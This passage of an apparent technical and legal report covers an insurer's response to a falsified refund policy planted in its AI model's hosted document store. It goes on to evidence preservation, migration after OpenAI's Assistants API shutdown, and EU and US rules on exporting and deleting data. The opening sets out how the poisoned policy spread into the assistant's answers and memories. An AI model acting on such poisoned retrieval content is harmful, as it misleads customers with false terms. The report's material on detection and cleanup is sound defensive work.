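A wider search for words such as "refund", "cancel" and "second month" may find memories that the log missed. It will also return many genuine ones, which someone has to compare with the customers' policies. A memory may preserve the effect of the false rule without using its words. The note "customer will wait until March before deciding" looks harmless, even if the customer is waiting only because the assistant promised a refund.

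An agent may change a memory while an employee is reading it. To keep the employee from changing or deleting text they haven't seen, their software can send Anthropic a hash of the text it read along with the request. If the memory no longer matches the hash, Anthropic rejects the request, and the employee can read the new text.

Encrypted reasoning and compacted conversations cannot be searched, so the insurer should restart any open conversation in which the system retrieved the false policy. It should also search the documents that employees have written since day 0, in case someone copied the false terms. A second search a week later would find memories that the system recreated from a conversation the insurer overlooked.

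### Erasing data and preserving evidence

A court order can override a provider's promise to delete data within 30 days. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve customers' content, including chats and API data that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) is the main public explanation for customers, but it also presents OpenAI's side of the lawsuit.

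The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero-data-retention agreement. It didn't cover ChatGPT Edu, and the court clarified on May 27, 2025, that the order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise either. OpenAI's obligation to retain new data ended on September 26, 2025. In October, OpenAI still held some user data from April to September because the newspaper continued to demand it, but the company no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

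OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad, broke its privacy commitments to users, and rested on speculation that the data might contain something useful. A reasonable argument for the order is that nobody can recover a deleted conversation, and the company deleting them was the defendant. If the court had waited until the plaintiffs could prove which conversations mattered, those conversations might already have been gone.

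Under the order, an insurer that deleted a customer's messages from the API in July 2025 could no longer use them to investigate an error, but it also couldn't tell the customer that they had been erased. OpenAI kept the preserved data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI's statement refers to API content in general and doesn't mention hosted document stores, so it is unclear whether a poisoned policy deleted during that period would have been preserved.

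The order did not affect customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had no stored prompts or answers to preserve. But a court could order the insurer to preserve any log it keeps of those answers.

The insurer may face the same conflict on a smaller scale. The false policy, the assistant's answer and the memory are all evidence if the customer sues over the refund. Deleting them on day 45 could look like an attempt to hide the mistake, even if the insurer only wanted to stop the assistant from repeating it. But the customer, or others whose data is in the old store, may want their information erased.

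The insurer can avoid much of the conflict by keeping the evidence separate from the data the assistant uses. It can save the false policy, the relevant answers and the memory versions in restricted storage, with hashes and the date of collection, then delete them from the live system. This stops the assistant from repeating the policy but still lets an investigator or a court examine it.

The insurer should keep only the evidence relevant to the dispute, not the entire old store, which contains 9,999 other policies that are probably mostly unrelated. Once the insurer has compared those policies with its originals and saved any that differ, it can delete the old store. OpenAI would then remove the store's contents from its servers 30 days later, or on day 75 if the insurer finished on day 45, unless another legal order prevented it.

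## Records of moving hosted data to another provider

Once the insurer has removed the false refund rule, it may decide to move its policies to another provider. Few public records of such moves exist, and the fullest one covers a move between two products of the same company. On August 26, 2026, OpenAI shut down its Assistants API, and operators that wanted to stay had to switch to its Responses API. OpenAI wanted to keep these customers and already held their files, so moving to a competitor is probably harder than this switch was.

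### The end of the Assistants API

The Assistants API ran chatbots on OpenAI's servers. It stored an "assistant" for each bot, which combined a choice of model with instructions and tools, and a "thread" of messages for each conversation. OpenAI's early plan, quoted in the forum thread *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?*, was to retire the API in the first half of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gave formal notice on August 26, 2025, a year before the shutdown. That is twice the minimum notice OpenAI promises for generally available models. In the email, which a customer of the software company Zoho posted under the title *Deprecation Notice*, OpenAI promised access until the shutdown date and recommended moving to the Responses API.

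In June 2026, OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* said there would be no automated tool for moving conversations, so operators had to do it themselves. It advised them to start new chats in the new system and copy old ones "as necessary". Its sample code copied the messages from one thread into a new conversation, but the operator had to know the thread's ID already.

An operator that used this code unchanged would have lost evidence. The code copies each message's text and whether the user or the assistant wrote it, but not the message's date, its citations or the separate record of tool calls. The June version also dropped images without an error message, because it prepared an entry for each image but never added the entry to the copy. OpenAI has since corrected that line. In the insurer's case, the copied conversation would still contain the refund promise but not the citation to the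 false policy.

Since the shutdown, operators can no longer make even this incomplete copy. The current version of OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* warns that the call for retrieving thread messages no longer works and tells operators to use the messages their own applications stored. An operator that relied on OpenAI to keep its conversations may have none.

OpenAI offered a button that turned an assistant into a "prompt", a stored object that held the same instructions. But on June 3, 2026, twelve weeks before the Assistants API closed, OpenAI announced that it would retire prompt objects too, on November 30. An operator that pressed the button on the last possible day had 96 days before it had to move its instructions again. In *Migrate from prompt objects*, OpenAI tells operators to put the text into their own code. Some developers disliked this because they could no longer fix a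 prompt without releasing new software. But it is better for an operator that may want to leave, because instructions in its own files work with any provider.

Operators had some warning that they would have to do this work themselves. When OpenAI replaced the first version of the Assistants API in 2024, it didn't move assistants or threads automatically either, according to its *How does the launch of Assistants API v2 affect my Assistants*. OpenAI gave users more help when it closed its video app, Sora, in April 2026. It provided a page with an export button and promised to email them when the copy was ready, according to *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

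### What developers lost and what they kept

A developer started the forum thread *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026) the day after OpenAI shut down the API and the company's help bot stopped working. A former employee had typed the bot's instructions into OpenAI's website, and nobody had another copy. Every request for them returned a "not found" error. OpenAI's documentation chatbot wrongly told the developer that existing assistants could still be retrieved.

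The developer described the vector store (OpenAI's name for a hosted document store) that held the company's documents as "untouched and readable". This is one person's account, but it fits the system's design, because vector stores have their own API calls and the Responses API also searches them.

A store that survived the migration could still appear broken. In *Migrate assistant to responses API?*, a developer's store was listed as having its one file ready, but the request failed because the new API didn't accept the old way of attaching a store. In the thread *Assistants API → Responses API*, another developer explained that operators now have to track which store belongs to which customer or application and supply its ID themselves. Previously, the assistant held that link. An operator with hundreds of stores and no list of its own could therefore keep every document but not know which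 store to search.

Some operators recovered their instructions from logs. One developer in the recovery thread found the full text in old API responses. Another tried the logs without success and complained that OpenAI's emails had announced the end of an API but never the deletion of customers' content. A third found the text in traces their company had been sending to Langfuse, an outside logging service. This developer had known about the shutdown but didn't realize the company still used the API until customers complained within hours. They suggested that OpenAI should have blocked the API a week early while keeping the data, so that forgotten applications would fail while there was still time to rescue them.

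The old threads may still exist on OpenAI's servers, although operators can no longer read or delete them through the old calls. *Deprecations* defines a shutdown as the end of access, and OpenAI's *Assistants API (v2) FAQ* states that the service stored uploaded data until a user deleted it.

The shutdown also affected people who had never written software for OpenAI's API. OpenWidget, which makes chat windows for websites, switched off its Assistants integration on August 25. In *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026), it told website owners that their chat history would disappear from its product and that they should export it from OpenAI before August 26 if they wanted a copy. In *Assistants API Compatibility Shim* (2026), another company, nexgendata, advertised a one-time tool for copying threads and a proxy that kept old requests working, though the only evidence for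 either is the seller's description.

### How each kind of data moves

Suppose the insurer has also used some of the memory services described earlier and wants to move from OpenAI or Google to a competitor. The data it can take depends on what it can export and what the new provider's software can use.

| Data | Getting it out | Using it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | From the insurer's own copies; OpenAI usually refuses downloads and Google deletes the files | Yes |
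| Extracted text | One file at a time from OpenAI; no documented way from Google | Yes, but without images or page layout |
| Embeddings | Only from a database the insurer owns | Only with the same embedding model |
| Metadata, such as policy numbers | Yes from OpenAI, with search results | Yes, after conversion to the new format |
| Memories | As files from Anthropic; customer by customer from Microsoft | As text, which a new agent may use differently |
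| Conversation records | While the service runs, and usually only with the right IDs | As text, often without citations or tool results |
| Encrypted state | The insurer can keep a copy | No |
| Search settings | Chunk sizes, filters and limits, if recorded | Partly, since the ranker and query rewriter stay behind |

The metadata is small, but a mistake with it could do a lot of damage. If the policy numbers are lost in the move and someone removes the search filter to get the assistant working again, the assistant will answer customers' questions using other people's policies.

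An operator without its original files can rebuild its index inside OpenAI as often as it likes, but to rebuild it anywhere else it has only the extracted text. After a fault in September 2025, OpenAI (2025) advised customers to remove files they had added over a period of about 21 hours and add them again. An operator can do that without the originals, because it can attach an uploaded file to a store by its ID even if OpenAI won't let it download the file.

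The insurer should also check the assistant's memories for traces of the false refund rule before it moves them.

### Why the embeddings have to be computed again

For a question with embedding q and a chunk with embedding c, a common measure is

similarity = (q · c) ÷ (‖q‖ ‖c‖),

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Take embeddings of only two numbers. Suppose the old model represents both a refund question and the clause that answers it as (1, 0), so their similarity is 1. A new model might capture meaning equally well but represent both as (0, 1), and their similarity would again be 1. If the insurer keeps the old embedding of the clause and uses the new model for the question, the similarity is

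(0 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ (1 × 1) = 0,

and the best match in the collection looks unrelated. Real models differ in more complicated ways than this quarter turn. If their lists also differ in length, the software can't do the calculation at all.

An operator that owns its index could avoid recomputing its embeddings by continuing to buy question embeddings from the old provider. For example, OpenAI sells text-embedding-3-large, the model its Assistants tool used, as a separate service. But the operator would still depend on the company it was trying to leave, and recomputing is cheap.

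### What the move would cost the insurer

The insurer's policies contain 80 million tokens, but because the chunks overlap, the embedding model has to process 152 million. OpenAI charges $0.13 per million tokens for *text-embedding-3-large*, so the bill would be $19.76. With the smaller *text-embedding-3-small*, at $0.02 per million, it would be $3.04. A competitor that charged ten times OpenAI's higher price would still cost the insurer less than $200.

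Retesting the answers costs far more than embedding. As with a rebuilt index, the new provider's search may return different chunks, and a different language model writes the answers. OpenAI advises customers who change models to run representative requests on both and compare the results before switching. Suppose the insurer runs 300 questions on both systems and an employee takes three minutes to check each answer against the policy. Checking the 600 answers takes 30 hours, or $1,800 at $60 an hour, about 90 times the embedding bill. These figures are guesses, but the embedding bill would still be tiny by comparison, especially if the insurer ran each question several times, as a careful one would.

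After the old system shuts down, the insurer can compare the new answers only with the old ones it saved. It should also keep the test questions outside the provider's systems. OpenAI made its Evals platform for such tests read-only on October 31, 2026, and scheduled it to close on November 30.

Records that nobody exported are the most serious loss, because they often can't be recovered at any price. The Assistants API allowed 1,000 read requests a minute, so the insurer's software could have copied all 45,000 answers in about 45 minutes if each belonged to a separate short conversation. After the shutdown, the insurer might have to settle a refund dispute from the customer's screenshot. Lost instructions can in principle be rewritten, but an assistant's instructions could run to 256,000 characters, the length of a short novel. Someone rewriting them from memory may leave out the sentence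 that kept the assistant from promising refunds.

### Three degrees of memory lock-in

Harrison Chase (2026) argues in *Your harness, your memory* that switching models has been fairly easy only because providers kept nothing between requests. He says that once a provider keeps an assistant's memory, the operator loses that memory by leaving. Chase works at LangChain, which makes and sells hosting for Deep Agents, an open-source harness that stores memories in a database of the operator's choice. The post ends by recommending Deep Agents.

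Chase ranks the arrangements by how much they hide:

- **"Mildly bad":** the operator runs its own harness but stores conversations on the provider's servers, as with OpenAI's Responses API. Chase's objection is that it can't change models and resume an old conversation.
- **"Bad":** the operator runs a closed harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. The harness may leave files on the operator's computers, but the operator doesn't know how it uses them and so can't transfer them to another harness.
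- **"Worst":** the whole harness and the long-term memory are behind the provider's API. Chase's example is Anthropic's Managed Agents, and the claim is that operators then have no ownership of the memory and no view of it.

An operator can list the messages in an OpenAI conversation, send them as plain text to another company's model and carry on, so the claim about stored conversations is too strong. The operator does lose the encrypted reasoning and any compacted history, which Chase rightly describes as useless outside OpenAI's products. The Assistants shutdown suggests a different worry, because conversations that were easy to copy on August 25 were unavailable two days later.

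Operators of Managed Agents can read and edit the memory files, so the claim of no visibility is wrong for this service. They can also export the files, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. If the insurer used this service, it could copy every memory, remove the false refund note and give the rest to another company's agent.

Chase's argument about the harness is stronger. The harness determines which files the model sees, where in the input they appear and what survives compaction, so the same file can affect two agents differently. A note that a customer wants short answers has no effect if the new agent never opens it. Neither Chase nor Anthropic measures how much of a memory's benefit survives a move. Anthropic quotes a customer, Rakuten, reporting that its agents made 97 percent fewer first-pass errors with memory. A testimonial on a product page is weak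 evidence, but if the figure is even roughly right, an operator whose memories stopped working after a move would notice quickly.

The post's most vivid example doesn't support its conclusion very well. Chase had an email assistant that learned preferences and tone over several months, until someone accidentally deleted it. A new one made from the same template was much worse, and Chase had to teach it everything again. This shows that memory is valuable, but the assistant ran on LangChain's own platform, so the problem was the lack of a backup.

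### Changing the model without moving the documents

Some software lets an operator change models and keep its document search. LiteLLM's *File Search in the Responses API* describes one example, which accepts requests in OpenAI's format and sends them to whichever model the operator names. LiteLLM passes requests for OpenAI models on to OpenAI. If the model's provider lacks the same search tool, as Anthropic does, LiteLLM offers the model a search function, runs the search itself when the model calls it, and returns the answer in OpenAI's format.

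The insurer's programmers could then switch from GPT-4.1 to Claude by changing one line of code. LiteLLM's examples use the same store ID with both models, and LiteLLM accepts OpenAI's own IDs, so Claude could apparently answer from policies still in OpenAI's store. That would help if OpenAI's model were down or had become too expensive, but not if the insurer had lost confidence in the store.

The shared format can also hide a loss of evidence. LiteLLM warns that citations may be empty if the database behind the search doesn't return file details. The insurer's software would keep running because the answer would still have the expected format, and people might not notice the missing citations until the next complaint. Even when citations appear, a different search may have produced them. The insurer should log which model and search handled each answer, or it could later compare records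 that look alike but were produced differently.

### When a government forces the change

The largest forced change of AI provider so far began on February 27, 2026, when President Trump directed US agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over limits on military use of its model, Claude.

Within days, the State Department switched its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). Employees with custom setups on Claude had until March 6 to choose another model. The switch moved the chatbot's data back from June 2025 to May 2024, but these dates refer to the models' training data, not to documents State had stored. Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*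 reports that the Department of Health and Human Services pointed its staff to ChatGPT and Gemini.

State may soon have to switch again, because OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 from its API on January 14, 2027. OpenAI gave only three months' notice, although its policy is to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. An operator that counts on six months to retest could run out of time.

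In *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Air Force Times, the head of a military contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for Claude could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir's intelligence and targeting platform, Maven, relied on prompts and workflows that its builders had created with Claude Code, so the company would have to rebuild parts of it. Developers expected to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data, and some staff went back to Excel.

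By the officials' account, the estimate was too pessimistic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, put the move at about 90 percent complete in September and said Maven's part was finished "months ago". *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a month later Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said Claude had "already" been replaced with no effect on operations. Both men have reasons to make the change look easy. Michael led the negotiations that broke down, and Sankar credits the ability to switch models for Palantir's commercial growth.

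None of these accounts describes anyone moving stored documents, memories or conversations out of Anthropic's systems. The most likely explanation is that there was little to move. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, describes Claude as sitting "on top" of existing software, and a source close to Palantir says swapping the model itself is simple. The documents were presumably in the government's own systems all along, as they would be for an insurer that runs its own retrieval. This is an inference, because the Defense Department declined to discuss the details.

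There also appears to be no public account of a company that moved a hosted document store to a competitor after a security incident. Companies rarely publicize such incidents, and one with clean originals may have uploaded them elsewhere without writing about it. The insurer's best substitute for such an account is to rehearse a move. It could load 100 policies into a competitor's store, at an embedding cost of about 20 cents, copy their labels and a few memories, and run its test questions there. It could also block its access to the current provider for an hour on a quiet night, much as the Langfuse user wished OpenAI had done, and see which applications stop working.

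## What the law lets an operator inspect, export and delete

If the insurer operates in the European Union, the law may entitle it to more than its provider's interface allows, especially when it leaves that provider. The main rules are in the EU Data Act (Regulation 2023/2854), which has applied since September 12, 2025, and has a chapter on switching between cloud services. The chapter protects customers in the EU wherever the provider is based, so if the insurer is Dutch, it could rely on these rules even with an American provider.

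### Whether the Data Act covers a hosted store

The Act regulates "data processing services", which let a customer use shared computing resources over a network on demand, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. The resources must be "configurable, scalable and elastic", and the customer must be able to start or stop using them quickly, with little help from the provider. The text doesn't mention AI models, and lawyers disagree about whether a model API fits the definition.

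Gauci, a Maltese lawyer, argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that the Act covers model APIs. A company that uses one signs up by itself, pays by the token and can increase its use at any time, so he thinks it is in substance buying computing power. The case is even stronger for platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, which run on a cloud service that the Act already covers. A consumer chat product is probably outside the Act because its users pay for answers rather than computing power.

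Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 Questions About the EU Data Act* supports a narrower reading. The law firm thinks software typically falls outside the Act if customers don't buy it to use computing resources and computing is incidental to its main function. A provider could argue that the insurer wants answers about policies and doesn't care what computers produce them.

Both readings draw on guidance from the European Commission (2026), under which software services are covered if they have all the features in the definition. The Commission also asks whether the customer uses the service itself or only something it makes possible, such as listening to music. The Dutch regulator, the ACM, published draft guidance in October. *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ACM thinks the customer must use the service precisely for its shared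 computing capacity. But if only one element of the definition is in doubt, the ACM would interpret it broadly.

Neither document is binding, and the ACM's is provisional, so the question will stay open until a court decides it. Latham & Watkins' *EU Data Act* (2025) predicted this uncertainty about AI before the rules took effect.

The insurer's argument is stronger for its hosted store than for the model. The Act's introduction lists storage and databases among the intended services, and OpenAI charges for the store per gigabyte per day. The insurer also chooses the chunk sizes, filters and expiry dates, so the store looks much more like a configurable database than a music service.

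Some of the chapter's rules, including the ban on switching charges, don't apply to a service built mostly for one customer and not sold widely. None of them apply to test versions that a provider offers for a limited time. Microsoft's memory service is still in preview, so Microsoft might argue that an operator using it has no right under the Act to export its memories.

### The timetable for leaving

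Suppose the insurer gives notice on December 7, 2026, and its contract uses the longest periods the Act normally allows.

| Stage | Limit in the Act | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At most two months | February 7, 2027 |
| Transition, while the service continues | At most 30 days | March 9, 2027 |
| Retrieval of remaining data | At least 30 days | April 8, 2027 |

After that, the provider must erase the insurer's data if the switch succeeded. If a 30-day transition is technically unfeasible, the provider can take up to seven months, but it must justify the delay within 14 working days of the request. The insurer can also extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks appropriate.

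This timetable suits a planned move better than an investigation. OpenAI keeps stored responses for 30 days by default, so a response stored on the day the insurer gave notice could be deleted a month before the notice period ends. The switching chapter doesn't suspend routine deletion, so the insurer should first download its evidence through the ordinary interface, then use its legal rights to get whatever the interface doesn't provide.

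The right to erasure is also tied to leaving the provider. The insurer can ask the provider to erase everything instead of moving it, but the contract then ends when the notice period does, so the insurer can't use this rule to remove one false policy and stay. The chapter also wouldn't have helped operators move from OpenAI's Assistants API to its Responses API, because switching means moving to another provider or to the customer's own infrastructure.

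### What the provider has to export

The Act defines exportable data as input and output data, including metadata, that the customer's use of the service directly or indirectly generates or helps to generate. It excludes trade secrets and data protected by intellectual property rights, whether these belong to the provider or a third party. The table applies this definition to the insurer, assuming that the Act covers the service. Neither the Commission's guidance nor Gauci's post addresses these items individually, so the ratings are inferences from the Act's text.

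| Data | Status | Argument for export | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original files and policy numbers | Clearly covered | The insurer supplied them | None, unless the provider has already deleted them |
| Customers' messages and the assistant's answers | Clearly covered | They are input and output | None, unless the provider has already deleted them |
| Extracted text and chunks | Arguable, probably covered | The words are the insurer's | The provider's software divided them |
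| Memories | Arguable, probably covered | The insurer's use generated them | They may reveal how the provider extracts facts |
| Rewritten queries, retrieved chunks and scores | Arguable | They are metadata about the insurer's use | Scores may reveal how the ranker works |
| Embeddings | Arguable | They come from the insurer's text | They may reveal a secret embedding model |
| Encrypted reasoning and compacted conversations | Probably excluded | The insurer's use generated them | They may reveal how the model works |

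Developers report that OpenAI refuses to let them download files they uploaded. If the Act covers the store (first row), a customer switching providers could demand those files. Google would also have to export the document text it still holds, if that text counts as exportable, though its guide describes no way to read the text back. It couldn't export the original files, because it deletes them after 48 hours.

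It is harder to tell whether the Act covers memories. Its definition of the data customers can take when they switch providers expressly includes output data. Gauci thinks the Act gives no access to model outputs as such, because its introduction excludes information that proprietary, complex algorithms derive from other data, but that passage concerns data from connected products such as cars. A trade-secret objection would also be weak for memories that operators can already read, as they can with Anthropic, AWS and Microsoft.

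The same reasoning helps with search records. OpenAI gives the retrieved chunks and their scores to any operator that asks, so it would struggle to call them secret when a customer leaves. A bigger problem is that the record may not exist, because the Act requires providers to export data but doesn't require them to log every search.

A provider could most plausibly keep embeddings secret if it made them with an unannounced model. If it sells the model separately, anyone could pay to generate the same embeddings. The insurer has little reason to argue about this, since recomputing its embeddings is cheap.

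For encrypted reasoning, the insurer's best argument is that exclusions must not "impede or delay the switching process", because an agent that has worked on a claim for hours might have to start again without its earlier reasoning. The provider would reply that the Act doesn't require it to disclose trade secrets and that a competitor's model isn't built to continue from that reasoning. The provider would probably win. It could also point out that the insurer already has the encrypted copy, though the insurer can't read it.

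Data excluded from export may also fall outside the Act's guarantee of erasure, which covers only exportable data and digital assets, such as applications that the customer has its own right to use. If encrypted reasoning is neither, the insurer would need a contract term or data protection law to make the provider delete it.

#### Format and help with the move

Until the EU adopts common technical standards for a type of service, a provider must export the data in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format" if the customer asks. One text file per policy, with a table of policy numbers, would satisfy this, but thousands of screenshots wouldn't. Providers must also offer open interfaces free of charge to help customers switch.

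They don't have to make the data work elsewhere. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, have to help customers get similar functionality from the new provider, and the Commission says even they don't have to rebuild the service there. The insurer could receive everything it is entitled to under the Act and still have to rebuild its index, adjust the search and retest its answers.

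### The end of switching charges

From January 12, 2027, providers can't charge for the work the Act requires when a customer switches, including transferring the data out. Until then, they can charge no more than their costs. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported on December 4 that the date had not changed.

The change will save this insurer almost nothing. Its store holds about 0.6 GB of text, so even a charge of 10 cents per gigabyte would come to six cents. The Act doesn't make the provider pay for retesting the answers, which is the largest cost of the move. A company with years of recorded calls would benefit more.

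Providers can still charge ordinary service fees until the contract ends, and a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. Morrison Foerster thinks a penalty equal to the whole remaining value of the contract could be open to challenge if it ignores the costs the provider avoids. *What the Data Act Actually Changes on 12 January 2027* (Stevens, 2026) highlights an exception for customers who use two providers side by side, which lets the first keep charging the cost of transferring data between them. That exception could apply if the insurer runs a long trial of a competitor's store before deciding to leave.

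### Possible amendments and enforcement

The Commission proposed changes to the Data Act in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. National governments agreed on their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They now have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the current text still applies.

Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes a Council compromise that would expressly allow early termination penalties and relax the rules for smaller providers' existing contracts. The compromise probably wouldn't affect a contract with OpenAI or Google, but it could affect an insurer that rents its document search from a small software company. A draft opinion for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) accepts the need to reduce burdens on small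 firms but warns that broad exemptions could weaken customers' right to take their data with them. *Data Act What impact on European SaaS startups and scaleups* (2025), from the startup association France Digitale, asks for software companies that operate independently of cloud infrastructure providers to stay outside the Act altogether.

Gauci expects the Omnibus to give providers stronger grounds for refusing to disclose trade secrets, through a change to Article 30(5). In the current Act, Article 30(5) covers the export format for switching, while the detailed rules on refusing to disclose trade secrets cover connected products. The effect on hosted stores is therefore uncertain.

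National authorities enforce the Act, and each country sets its own penalties. Latham & Watkins reported in August 2025 that French law allowed fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for some switching violations, or 5 percent for certain repeat offenses, and that a German draft allowed up to 4 percent. The Dutch insurer could complain to the ACM. A complaint might eventually lead to a ruling on whether the Act covers hosted stores, but the insurer is unlikely to recover a search record this way before the provider routinely deletes it.

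### Customers' rights over their own data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to the people whom data describes, in this case the insurer's customers, not to the companies that use the data. The insurer is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the model provider is its processor, which handles the data on the insurer's instructions.

A customer can ask the insurer for a copy of their personal data, have inaccurate data corrected and, in many circumstances, have data erased. The insurer normally has a month to respond. These rights can cover the policy, the conversation and a stored memory recording that the customer may cancel in the second month. The insurer can keep data it needs for a legal claim, such as the dispute over the refund, even if the customer asks for its erasure.

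The right to portability is narrower. It lets a person receive data in a machine-readable format and take it to another company, but it covers only data that the person "provided" and that the original company processes automatically, with consent or under a contract. In guidelines from 2017, European data protection authorities interpreted "provided" to include data observed while someone uses a service, but not data that the company infers from it.

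This makes only part of an assistant's memory portable for the customer. The customer's own messages are portable, and a memory that records a stated preference, such as a request to write in Dutch, probably is too. A memory that the customer "seems likely to cancel" is an inference, so the customer can see it by requesting access but can't demand it in portable form. If the Data Act covers memories, the insurer could export that inference to a new provider even though the customer couldn't.

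The GDPR gives the insurer no access rights of its own against the provider, but it requires their contract to make the provider follow the insurer's documented instructions, help it respond to customers, and delete or return the personal data at the end of the service, whichever the insurer chooses. The contract must also require the provider to supply the information needed to show that it meets these obligations, and to allow audits.

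These terms help with deletion more than with tracing an error. They cover an instruction to delete one customer's memory, which applies while the contract continues, unlike erasure under the Data Act. An audit could check whether the provider deletes what it promises to. But the audit is meant to check data protection, so the provider could reasonably object if the insurer used it to find out why the ranker put the false chunk in 14th place.

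An insurer may also be unable to give a customer a full copy of their data without the provider's help, because a compacted conversation may contain personal data that is encrypted and that the insurer can't read. As a processor, the provider has to assist only as far as possible, and it may say that it can't separate one customer's data from the model's other reasoning. An insurer that keeps its own readable log can at least give the customer everything that went into the conversation.

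The Digital Omnibus would also amend the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data, but the Council wants to keep the current one.

### Logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify dangerous situations and monitor how the systems work. An assistant that answers refund questions is probably not high-risk, but the insurer would face these rules if it used the same document store in a system that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals' life or health insurance, which the Act classifies as high-risk.

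The insurer would have to keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If it uses a hosted tool and the search record exists only on the provider's servers, the insurer may be able to argue that the record is outside its control. That would excuse it from keeping the record but leave it with no evidence. OpenAI's default period for stored responses is also about five months shorter than the six-month minimum, which is another reason for the insurer to keep its own log.

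Under the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into use under their own name. An insurer that builds its own pricing assistant on OpenAI's model could therefore be the assistant's provider, which brings heavier duties. OpenAI would have to document its model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it, but that documentation covers the model in general and wouldn't explain a particular answer.

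These logging rules were originally due to apply to insurance pricing from August 2, 2026. The EU has since amended the Act, and the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) lists revised deadlines among the changes. The Commission had proposed moving the date for this kind of system to December 2, 2027, at the latest, which would give the insurer up to 16 more months.

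### Audits and exit plans for financial firms

The insurer has stronger rights than most operators because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) specifies what its contracts with technology suppliers must contain. DORA has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025, with exceptions for some small ones. It applies even if a hosted store turns out not to be a data processing service under the Data Act.

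Every such contract must provide for the return of the firm's data in an easily accessible format if the supplier fails or closes the service, or when the contract ends. The Data Act's switching rules handle the closure of a service badly, as the Assistants API showed. The supplier must also help with an incident related to its service, either free or at a price agreed in advance. A falsified policy probably qualifies as an incident, because DORA's definition includes events that damage the integrity of data. The insurer could then ask the supplier for upload records that its ordinary interface doesn't show.

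When the service supports a "critical or important" function, DORA also requires the contract to give the insurer, its auditors and its regulator rights to inspect the supplier and copy relevant documents. The insurer must have a documented and tested plan for leaving the supplier. A chatbot for general questions might not qualify, but an assistant that decides claims probably would. The insurer makes this classification itself, and it could lose its best inspection right if it plays down the assistant's importance to save paperwork.

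Even this right has limits. If an inspection would affect other customers, a provider with thousands of them on the same servers can ask for another form of assurance, such as an independent auditor's report. The auditor might confirm that the provider controls access to its stores without mentioning the insurer's false policy.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Data Act's switching chapter, so an American insurer's right to export its store depends mainly on its contract. State privacy laws protect individuals. California's gives consumers the right to see, correct and delete their personal information, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that the right to see it covers inferences a business has drawn about them. But the law exempts much of the information that insurers hold under federal financial privacy rules.

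Insurance regulators offer a more useful tool. In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and many states have adopted it. The bulletin suggests that insurers' contracts with AI suppliers provide for audits or audit reports and require the supplier to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. But it is guidance for insurers and gives them no power over a supplier that refuses those terms.

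If the refund dispute went to a US federal court, either side could also try to subpoena the provider's records. A subpoena could cover material that no export function offers, but only if that material still exists.

When the United Kingdom left the EU, it kept the GDPR's main rights, including access, erasure and portability, and the required terms for processors. It didn't adopt the Data Act, so a British insurer would have no right to switch providers under the Act, although an Irish subsidiary that signed its own contract would. In July 2025, a Competition and Markets Authority inquiry concluded that transfer fees and technical barriers were harming competition in cloud services, and recommended a further investigation of AWS and Microsoft under newer powers.

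British insurers have rules similar to DORA's. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises them, expects contracts for important outsourced services to include access and audit rights, and expects firms to plan how they would leave. Insurers in London and Amsterdam therefore have similar rights to inspect, and the largest difference is in their right to switch.

### Reading the provider's contract

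Many of these rights depend on contract terms, so the insurer should read the main agreement together with the data processing terms and any special terms for financial firms. The Data Act requires the contract to list every category of data the customer can take and every category the provider withholds to protect its trade secrets. It also requires the provider to publish the formats it uses and warn customers about services that are very difficult to leave.

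For this insurer, the details to look for are:

- whether the export list names extracted text, memories and search records, or only "customer content";
- whether deletion covers embeddings, compacted conversations and other data made from a document, and how long backups remain;
- whether the insurer can tell the provider to pause routine deletion after an incident;
- whether an audit can cover records of a particular answer, or only the provider's general security controls;
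- how long the insurer can still retrieve data if the provider closes the service or suspends the account.

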